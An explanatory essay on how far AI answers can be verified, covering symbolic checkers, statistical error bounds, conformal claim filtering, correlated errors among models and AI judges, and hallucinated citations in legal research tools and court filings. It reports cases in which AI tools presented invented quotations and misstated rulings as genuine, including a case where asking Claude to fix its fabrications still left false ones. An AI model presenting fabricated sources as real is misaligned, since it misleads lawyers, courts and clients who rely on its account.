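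A sound checker also makes guessing safe. *Position: Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) compares two AI systems on miniF2F, a set of problems for theorem provers. One system makes a single attempt at each problem and proves about 53% of them. The other searches through many possible steps, has Lean check each one, and proves 95%. Lean rejects every invalid step, however many the system tries. Repeated attempts are riskier with Amazon's checks, because a mistranslated answer can pass.

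In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Only some have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement in each Lean proof matches the result the manuscript announces, and someone has to check the arguments in the other manuscripts line by line.

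### Bugs outside the proved part of software

A machine-checked proof about software depends on assumptions about the world outside the program. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. It found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. The bugs arose where an assumption behind the proofs was false, mostly where the proved code met unproved code.

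The proofs were still useful. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used random programs to test compilers, which translate source code into instructions a computer can run. One of these compilers, CompCert, has a proved core. The researchers found bugs in CompCert's unproved parts, but its core showed none of the errors they found in the corresponding parts of the other compilers.

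Sometimes software does exactly what its rules require, but the rules are wrong. Vatsa and colleagues mention cloud services that exposed the data of millions of customers because administrators had misunderstood what their access policies allowed. A proof that the services followed their policies would still have succeeded in these cases.

AI systems can now write many of the proofs, which reduces the work involved, but the proofs still depend on assumptions. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system that translates a program into a language with a well-tested verifier, then has an AI agent search for a proof. The agent doesn't need to be reliable, because the verifier rejects its bad suggestions. But the paper does not call the whole process end-to-end verification, because some of the translations and the description of the program's environment remain unproved. Buyers of verified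 military software should ask about the same gaps.

### The case for symbolic checkers, and the objections

Kong and colleagues use Sudoku to argue for symbolic checkers, programs that test an answer against explicit rules. A neural network called SATNet solved 98.3% of puzzles similar to those it had trained on, but only 3.2% of a harder set, most of which had fewer digits filled in. A newer network, AKOrN, solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles, but only after generating 4,096 candidate solutions for each. A conventional program can check a finished grid in under a microsecond. The researchers therefore propose using the network's solution if it passes the check and a conventional solver's if it doesn't, so that every solution obeys the rules, however inaccurate the network is.

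They recommend this design when people can specify the rules exactly, checking takes little computation and a violation would have serious consequences. Sudoku meets the first two conditions, because a solution is right if and only if it obeys the rules. Even here, the guarantee doesn't cover reading the puzzle. If a network that reads the digits from a photograph mistakes a 1 for a 7, the solver may return a correct solution to a different puzzle.

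Kong and colleagues respond to the objection that larger models will learn to follow rules without a checker. Their best argument is that a quick check shows which answers are wrong, which even a very accurate model doesn't do. They also point out that GPT-5 solved only 33% of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, but that model came out in August 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. They cite the theorem by Xu and colleagues too, but, as explained earlier, it concerns a truth constructed to contradict the model.

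Others argue that models can already call a solver when they need one. Kong and colleagues reply that the check should be compulsory, because a model may skip the call, give the solver the wrong problem or ignore its result. A compulsory check would prevent a model from skipping the call or ignoring the result, but it would not help when the model has given the solver the wrong problem, which may be the most common failure in law or medicine.

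The strongest objection for professional work is that real rules are vague, incomplete or disputed. Kong and colleagues answer that a system can prove the parts that are precise and estimate the rest, and that partial certification is better than none. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. It uses code to check whether a text contains a required word, and a language model to judge whether its tone is positive. A solver then combines the results. The researchers accept that the judgements about tone are "not absolute", so a final verdict that depends on one isn't a proof, even though a solver produces it.

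Partial certification is better than none if the user can see which part is certified. *Prove What You Can* (2026) checks each step of an argument separately and labels the whole argument as fully validated, partially validated or not validated. It doesn't count a step as wrong just because it can't translate or prove that step. The label predicted how reliable the answer was, so it gives a user more information than a pass or fail. The verdict on the fake doctor's note was also a partial certificate, but someone who saw only the word "valid" would have taken it for a complete one.

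Some researchers expect language models to become good enough at translation to make the other objections unimportant. Kong and colleagues welcome better translation because it would let solvers work on more problems, but they insist on a sound final check. That is reasonable, but even a sound check can pass a false answer if the rule was translated badly. Pramaana's promise of provably right answers about tax and law also depends on this translation.

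An employer could avoid much of the problem by making the encoded version of its leave policy the official one, so that the encoding could not differ from the policy. Some governments have tried something similar with tax law. The employer could also replace the chatbot's free-text question with a form that asks for working hours and a start date. Then no language model would have to interpret anything, and the proof would cover everything except whether the employee filled in the form correctly.

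## Can testing or a second check show that errors are rare enough?

A test covers parts of a system that a proof leaves out, such as the translation into logic and the final wording. It compares the finished answer with a reference answer, the one graders treat as right. The results can support an error bound, which is an upper limit on the error rate, given with a confidence level and stated conditions. How low that limit can go depends mainly on how many answers the testers check, and the most demanding uses would require checking more answers than anyone can.

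### What a test with no errors shows

Suppose a system gets each answer wrong with probability *p*, and testers ask it *n* questions. If the questions are independent, meaning that an error on one doesn't make an error on another more likely, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

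For more than about 30 questions, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

The 95% is the chance that the test would find at least one error in a system whose error rate is exactly at the limit, not the probability that the system's error rate is below the limit. If twenty companies tested systems with error rates exactly at the limit, about one of them would find no errors, and that company would be the most likely to publicise its result.

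In March 2026, AINGENS (2026), which sells software to medical writers, announced that its product MACg had produced no hallucinations in answers to 75 questions. A pharmacist compared each answer with the published paper it came from, so the test measured whether the answers were grounded in the papers. With no errors in 75 questions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/75), or about 3.9%. A system that got one answer in 26 wrong would still make no errors in 75 questions about 5% of the time.

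Even 3.9% is too optimistic, because the questions were not independent. AINGENS asked the same 15 questions about each of five papers. If MACg misread the layout of one paper's tables, it could get several answers about that paper wrong. A correlation of only 0.1 between errors on the same paper would make the 75 questions equivalent to about 75/(1 + 14 × 0.1) = 31 independent ones, and the limit would rise to about 9%. In the extreme case, where MACg handles each paper either perfectly or badly, the test has only five observations and can't rule out that MACg handles up to 45% of papers badly.

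The test also had only one rater, who may have missed some hallucinations. If she noticed four out of five, the upper limit on MACg's error rate would be 4.9%, rather than the 3.9% calculated from the errors she would report. AINGENS called the test a non-adversarial pilot and plans a larger one with several reviewers and harder questions. But its chief executive also claimed that "our test proves that it works", and 75 answers are too few to prove that.

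### How many answers a low error rate requires

The same formula gives the number of correct answers in a row needed to show, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is below a target. The checking times in this table assume that an expert takes five minutes to check each answer.

| Target error rate | Error-free answers needed | Time to check them | Errors in a billion answers at the target rate |
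|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 250,000 hours | 1,000 |

One expert would therefore need well over a year to show that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000, and a single error would raise the number of answers needed to about 47,000. Even at 99.99% accuracy, there would be 100,000 errors in a billion interactions, and Scaled Cognition expected its customers to exceed a billion interactions within a year.

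A test result applies only to questions like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability varies from one user to another, and that nobody knew how to predict it in one setting from tests in another. A legal assistant that passed 30,000 questions from commercial lawyers could still do badly with tenants who describe their problems in their own words.

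### Failure rates near one in a billion

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini report that civil airliners are required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

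Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of about ten billion hours before failing. Testers would therefore wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at the same time.

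Developers can also fix each bug they find and use the trend in failures to predict the reliability of the corrected program. But the most frequent bugs appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures became 3.7 times as long, but only after total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for six other programs to the aviation standard, and in every case finding the last necessary bug would have taken tens or hundreds of thousands of years. A fix can also introduce a new bug, so the program needs another long run without failures before anyone can trust it.

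A clean record is weak evidence even about the near future. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 error-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. If we count answers instead of hours, MACg's 75 error-free answers would give it about a 50% chance of 75 more and a 7% chance of 1,000 more.

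An observer who starts with good reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt that such reasons are usually strong enough. For instance, a company might argue that its development method has always worked. If the method succeeded in all ten previous uses, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8% that the new product falls short.

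These conclusions have influenced engineering standards. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but includes the caveat that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

An AI system that answers questions is easier to test than a flight computer, which may process ten inputs a second throughout a flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing it to the aviation standard would take 16 days. Language models are closer to that case, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But somebody still has to decide whether each answer is right, and the checking times in the table suggest that this is the slow part in law and medicine.

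### Deleting the claims most likely to be wrong

Instead of measuring a system's error rate and hoping it is low enough, a developer can choose a permitted rate and make the system withhold whatever would exceed it. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods for doing this. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted it to written answers, which their system shortens by deleting doubtful claims. The procedure has five steps:

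1. Collect a calibration set of *n* questions like those users will ask. Have the model answer them, and split each answer into separate claims.
2. Score every claim. In the version that worked best, GPT-4 answered each question five more times, and a claim's score was the number of those answers that repeated it.
3. Have people check the claims. For each question, find the lowest threshold at which every claim that survives is supported.
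4. Put the *n* thresholds in order, from lowest to highest. Select the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the permitted error rate.
5. For each new question, delete the claims that score below the selected threshold.

The guarantee is that

P(every remaining claim is supported) ≥ 1 − *α*

With 99 calibration questions and a permitted error rate of 10%, the system uses the 90th-lowest threshold. A new question also has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold the system uses, in which case every remaining claim is supported.

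This proof holds however the model works and however poor the scores are, but poor scores make the system delete more. Guaranteeing a very low error rate takes a large calibration set. A 99.99% guarantee, for example, needs at least 9,999 checked questions, because with fewer the required position is beyond the end of the list and the system has to delete everything.

Mohri and Hashimoto tried the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. They counted a claim as supported if it was factual or a matter of opinion. On short biographies, the share of answers with no unsupported claim rose from under a third to about 80%, but the method deleted about half of the claims. On mathematics problems, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method deleted only 10% of the claims. The shortened biography of a Canadian journalist still covered his newspaper career,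 books and teaching, but omitted his date of birth and award nominations.

Answers to medical questions can lose many more of their claims. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that with a 90% guarantee, the original scoring kept an average of only 24% of the claims, and their improved scoring kept 39%. When they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, the 90% guarantee required deleting almost the entire answer. They propose lowering the guarantee for each question until most of the answer survives, which meant a 63% guarantee for the vaccine answer.

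Deletion can also make an answer misleading. Suppose a system's draft answer to a tenant includes two claims, that she has 21 days to appeal and that she needs the court's permission first. Both are true, but if the second scores badly, the system will delete it and the guarantee will still hold. The tenant could then file on time and lose her appeal because she never asked for permission.

An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so it satisfies the guarantee. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measured how many answers were not empty, and whether they contained enough to answer the question. It found that strict guarantees often left answers empty or useless, even though the models had been given a document containing the answer. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) criticises filtering for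 the same reason, and proposes changing how the model generates its answers instead of deleting claims afterwards.

### When a conformal guarantee fails

Like other average guarantees, this one can fail for the people who need it most. Cherian and colleagues found that filtered answers were less likely to be fully correct when they were about subjects that rarely appeared in the model's training data. A patient with a rare disease would get less protection than the stated figure suggests. Even with a separate threshold for each group of questions, no method can guarantee a useful answer to each individual question without strong assumptions about the data.

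The guarantee also holds only on average across the calibration sets a developer might have collected. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data at random, calibrated on one half and tested on the other. The share of fully supported answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits. A buyer whose system was calibrated on a few dozen questions could therefore get a share well below the target. A larger calibration set reduces this variation.

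The questions and answers used for calibration must also be of the same kind as those the filter is later used on. Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and then used it on answers from a different model. The share of fully supported answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. A company that replaces its model with a newer one would take the same risk unless it recalibrated the filter.

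In another experiment, they replaced some of the true claims in the answers with plausible false ones, and the share of fully supported answers fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set too restored that share, but left many more answers empty. In practice, a developer doesn't know how many plausible falsehoods a model will produce next month.

### Errors in the reference answers

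Both kinds of guarantee depend on somebody knowing the right answers. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in earlier evaluations by paid online workers, so they checked all their claims themselves. They can do that for 150 answers, but a company that needs 30,000 checked probably has to hire people or use another model.

Widely used tests contain mistakes too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with more than 12,000 questions. All 37 gave answers that were marked wrong on the same 160 questions. On one of these, every model chose the same option, and on six more, 36 did. The paper concludes that the models agreed because the test was flawed.

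Errors of this kind limit the error rate that a test can certify. Every wrong answer either disagrees with the reference answer or matches a reference answer that is itself wrong. Therefore

true error rate ≤ rate of disagreement + error rate of the reference answers

Suppose a system agrees with all 30,000 reference answers, and 1% of those are wrong. The test shows that the rate of disagreement is below 0.01%, but the system's true error rate could be as high as 1.01%. More questions from the same source won't help. To certify an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the testers need reference answers that are wrong less than once in 10,000. A 95% conformal guarantee likewise supports only 92% if the people who check the claims wrongly approve 3% of the answers.

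Testers often re-examine the questions where a system's answer differed from the reference answer. This finds the mistakes that lowered the system's score, but not those it shares with the reference. To find those, testers also have to check a random sample of the answers that agreed. If a sample of 300 contained no mistakes, the upper bound on the rate of shared mistakes among those answers would be about 1%.

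Shared mistakes are especially likely when another model supplies the reference answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used leading models to judge other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger when the judge and the other model came from the same company. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves.

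### Does a second model catch what the first one misses?

Some companies sell a second check as the solution to AI errors. IO+'s *New platform pits Claude, Chat GPT, and Grok against each other* (2026) describes Vera, a Dutch startup whose platform aims to eliminate hallucinations by having rival models check one another. Claude writes an answer, GPT checks its facts, Grok looks for weak arguments, and Perplexity searches the web for sources. The article gives no error rate for the finished answers.

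The calculation in favour of such a chain is simple. If two checks each miss 5% of errors and do so independently, they both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. With three checks, only about one error in 8,000 would get through. But if the checks tend to miss the same errors, the joint rate is much higher. For two checks that each miss a share *m* of errors, with a correlation of *ρ* between their misses, it is

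*m*² + *ρ* × *m*(1 − *m*)

If *m* is 5% and the correlation is 0.5, both checks miss about 2.6% of errors, ten times the figure for independent checks. The second check then catches only about half of the errors that the first one missed.

Two checks can miss the same errors even if neither copied anything from the other. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose that 90% of errors are easy to spot and each of two checks misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are subtle and each check misses 41%. Each check then misses 5% of errors overall. Even if the checks are independent within each group, both miss about 1.7% of all errors, nearly seven times the 0.25% you would get by multiplying 5% by 5%.

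Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that showed the effect in conventional software. Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on only 0.07% of inputs, but versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that a long test can miss this. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that they fail independently.

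### How often different models make the same mistake

Language models have much more in common than separately written programs do, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas they would have matched 33% of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

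Some of this agreement arises because one wrong option is more tempting than the rest. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for that and still found that 38 models shared more failures on ten tests than chance would explain. The excess was about half as large among the pairs whose writing patterns differed most, as measured by how well a compression program could shorten their texts together. A company might therefore do better to choose a checker that writes differently from the main model than one with a different brand name, though the study shows only an association.

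Models that grade other models' work also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. Ten such judges provide about as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. If two checks each missed 5% of errors, with a correlation of 0.21 between their misses, both would miss the same 1.2% or so of errors.

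A majority vote among models can fail when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which model to believe.

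Agreement can still be useful when models make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that a vote among separately trained models can select right answers better than a model trained to grade reasoning step by step. In its analysis, the vote helps to the extent that the models' errors are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated errors are more likely in arithmetic, where there are many ways to get a sum wrong, than in law, where every model's training text may contain the same outdated rule.

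A check that uses different evidence is therefore more promising than another opinion from a similar model. If Claude and GPT both learned the old limit for an appeal, a search of the current statute could reveal the mistake, while a third model might confirm the mistake. Vera's web search could help if it finds the current statute and not an old article about it. A human reviewer also brings different knowledge, but she is less independent if she reads the AI's answer first. Doctors, for example, are known to rely too much on AI advice.

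A buyer can test a model and its checker together on new questions and count only the wrong answers that the checker lets through, without estimating how correlated their errors are. If experts find no errors in about 3,000 released answers, the error rate among released answers is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, as long as the questions are independent and typical of real use. The experts should reach their own answers before they see the system's, and without help from a similar model, or they may approve the errors that the checker missed.

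## What does the evidence show in law?

When an AI system cites a judgment, a lawyer has five things to check, listed here roughly in order of difficulty. Software can do the first two by looking things up, but the other three depend at least partly on someone reading the judgment.

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | A search by volume and page number |
| Is the quotation exact? | A search of the judgment's text |
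| Does the case support the point? | A careful reading of the judgment |
| Is it still good law? | A citator (a service that records how later courts treated each case), plus some reading |
| Would a court apply it here? | A lawyer's judgement, until a court rules |

Even the first check has to cover the whole citation. In *Schlichter v. Kennedy*, a California appeal court considered four false citations that paired real case names with the wrong volume and page numbers. *Lawyer's "Repeated Claims That the Spurious Citations Resulted from Clerical Errors..."* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) reports that the court pointed out that a search by volume and page would have shown that the cited cases did not exist. A program that searched only by name would have found four real cases and passed all four citations, although none of those cases supported the point in the lawyer's brief.

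### The Stanford study of 2024

For *Hallucination-Free?*, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested three commercial research tools in spring 2024. They posted a preprint that May and published the final version in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research searched large collections of cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles and guides by the company's own lawyers.

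All three used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. A Thomson Reuters executive had claimed that this reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero".

The researchers preregistered the study, which means that they lodged their plan and questions with an outside organisation before running the test. They therefore couldn't choose questions afterwards to make the tools look worse. There were 202 questions:

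- 80 on general legal research, including some from practice papers for the bar exam
- 70 on law that differs between courts or had recently changed
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote a particular judgment
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel

A response counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. It counted as accurate if it was correct and cited valid support, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave correct information without citations.

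| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have similar figures in the last column, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. Among complete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's contained a hallucination, compared with nearly half for each of the Thomson Reuters tools. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without a database, though the direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

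An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a single false sentence, so longer answers were at greater risk. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. The tools also tended to fail for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, while 61% of Westlaw's involved faulty reasoning, often after the tool had found relevant documents.

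### Real sources that don't support the answer

Many of the hallucinated answers cited real cases. Lexis+ AI wrote that a new Missouri law made it a crime to sleep or camp on state land without permission, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The judgment describes that law, but Lexis+ AI did not mention that Missouri's Supreme Court struck it down in the same judgment. The citation would pass a check that the case exists, and a text search would find the law in the judgment.

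An exact quotation can mislead in the same way. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property protection for digital content in the online game *Second Life*. The judgment contains almost those words, but the court was describing an announcement by the game's owner.

Citators, which check whether a case has been overturned, can also miss outdated law. Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the US Supreme Court had overruled the case that set it, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, in 2022. The answer cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which had described the test. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, so a citator check would not have flagged it.

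Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. The researchers suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any that its citator had flagged. If so, this safeguard left the overruled rule in the answer while removing the citation a lawyer needed to find the mistake.

### The dispute over the results

The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, and critics objected that it was the wrong one. Their objection was reasonable, because a tool that draws only on practice guides will struggle with questions about particular judgments. But the researchers noted that Thomson Reuters marketed the Practical Law collection for general legal research and had not made Westlaw AI-Assisted Research generally available to researchers.

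They then ran the same questions on the Westlaw tool between 23 and 27 May, and the team's public summary, Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), included the results by 30 May. This answered the objection about the product, but the results were worse for Thomson Reuters, because the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the first tool.

Both companies disputed the findings. According to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found a lower hallucination rate, and offered to work with Stanford on benchmarks. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the researchers had finished testing the first. LLRX quotes a critic who considers the objections serious but complains that the companies relied on private data instead of publishing independent tests.

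Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, and they acknowledge that their figures don't estimate how often lawyers see hallucinations in everyday use. Estimating that would require knowing what customers ask, and only the companies have that information. Still, a single confirmed hallucination disproves the claim that a tool avoids them, and the study found dozens. LexisNexis's narrower promise of real links is harder to refute, since a link to *Byrd* does open the judgment.

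### Newer tools and a human comparison

The study describes products from spring 2024, but people still cite it as if it described current ones. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* stated in the present tense that legal research systems hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. LLRX warns against this, because the researchers tested neither Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, nor the CoCounsel version Thomson Reuters released in August 2025. The newer products may be much better, but the 2024 figures can't show by how much.

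Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published a more recent test in October 2025, its *VLAIR* report on legal research. ChatGPT and three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) answered 200 questions about US law. Half of the overall score was for accuracy, which required an answer to be correct in substance with no incorrect elements. The rest depended on whether the answer cited good support and was easy to understand.

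Unlike the Stanford study, this one also tested lawyers. A US law firm supplied them, and they answered without generative AI, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). In a press release, Alexi reported scoring 80% for accuracy, compared with 71% for the lawyers. If each answer was marked either right or wrong, Alexi got about 40 of the 200 questions wrong and the lawyers about 58. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four AI products scored within four points of one another.

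These results give a buyer choosing between an AI system and an unaided lawyer good reason to take the system seriously, but they don't support a guarantee of true answers. The AI products' advantage was also uneven. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* notes that they struggled with questions that covered several jurisdictions, and Scott (2025), in *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*, reports that lawyers still did better on issues that needed more nuance.

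The results also don't show how the largest publishers' products perform. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent, and according to Artificial Lawyer, at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results will tend to favour the products that did well. Vals AI had tested CoCounsel in February 2025 on tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions about them, but not on legal research.

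### A brief drafted with a professional tool

In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, described what happened when a lawyer used CoCounsel to draft a brief and didn't check it properly. The lawyer's client, John Farris, had pleaded guilty to drug trafficking and was appealing against the longer sentence he received for playing a leading role. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

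The three citations the court questioned referred to real authorities, but each contained an invented quotation. One quotation was attributed to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines, and the other two to earlier judgments of the same court. The judges could not find the same or similar words in any relevant authority, so a mix-up between sources was unlikely.

The brief also misrepresented both judgments. It said that the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed an increase like Farris's, when the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court had overturned an increase, but only because of how the trial court had counted the people involved. The brief quoted the judgment as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although he had admitted that he did.

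The lawyer said a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, and that he had then spent six hours adding to it. He accepted that the AI had produced the false quotations and that he had failed to verify them. The court removed him from the case, which delayed his client's appeal.

A text search would have exposed all three quotations in minutes, and anyone who then read the two judgments could have found the misstated rulings. If the draft had paraphrased the judgments instead of quoting them, only reading them would have revealed the errors.

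The court cited the Stanford study and warned that lawyers need to understand how technology can contribute to errors, even when it comes from a trusted provider. *Farris* is better evidence about current products than the study, because the lawyer's office acquired CoCounsel in August 2025. But it shows only that such errors still happen. Nobody outside the company knows how many briefs lawyers have drafted with CoCounsel or how many were free of errors.

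### Why 2,334 cases are not an error rate

The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known list of court decisions about AI errors. It contained 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes a case if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed (*AI Hallucination Cases*).

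Calculating an error rate from the 2,334 cases would require knowing how many court filings people have prepared with AI, and nobody knows that number. The rate would be about 2.3% if there have been 100,000 filings, but about 0.023% if there have been 10 million. The number of cases can also rise while AI systems improve, because more people use them.

The numerator is uncertain too. In *AI 'hallucinations' are a growing problem for the legal profession* (Hiltzik, 2025), Charlotin says he can cover only cases "where people got caught". A judge or an opponent can easily discover that a case doesn't exist, but may never notice that a real one has been subtly misdescribed. The list also covers the United States better than most countries, because information about US courts is easier to obtain.

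These gaps make the trend hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and he may be right. These figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 in late December 2025, which suggests that Charlotin has since found more than 200 older cases. The counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way, so some of the fall may disappear.

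Comparisons between groups of users have the same problem. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classified 64% of the entries in a British collection as involving people or companies without a lawyer. Lee warns that this doesn't show that they make mistakes more often than lawyers, partly because the collection includes suspected and disputed cases.

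Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. For the reasons above, we can't tell from the count whether the underlying problem is small or large. The recorded cases show that false citations are still reaching courts more than three years after a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

### Which legal errors can verification bound?

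A legal research tool can now tightly limit invented cases and quotations by looking up every citation before it displays an answer and withholding any that don't match. Testing this is quick because software can check the results against a database. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free results, which would take software a few hours to check and a lawyer weeks. The remaining risks are gaps in the database and bugs in the matching program, so testers should use a different database from the one the tool relies on.

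These checks would catch many of the errors that courts have noticed. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 20% were false quotations and 26% were misrepresentations of real cases. Invented cases and false quotations make up nearly three quarters of these errors, but probably a smaller share of all errors, because they are the easiest to detect.

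The check has to be a search for the cited material, not a request to the model to correct itself. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft that Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them.

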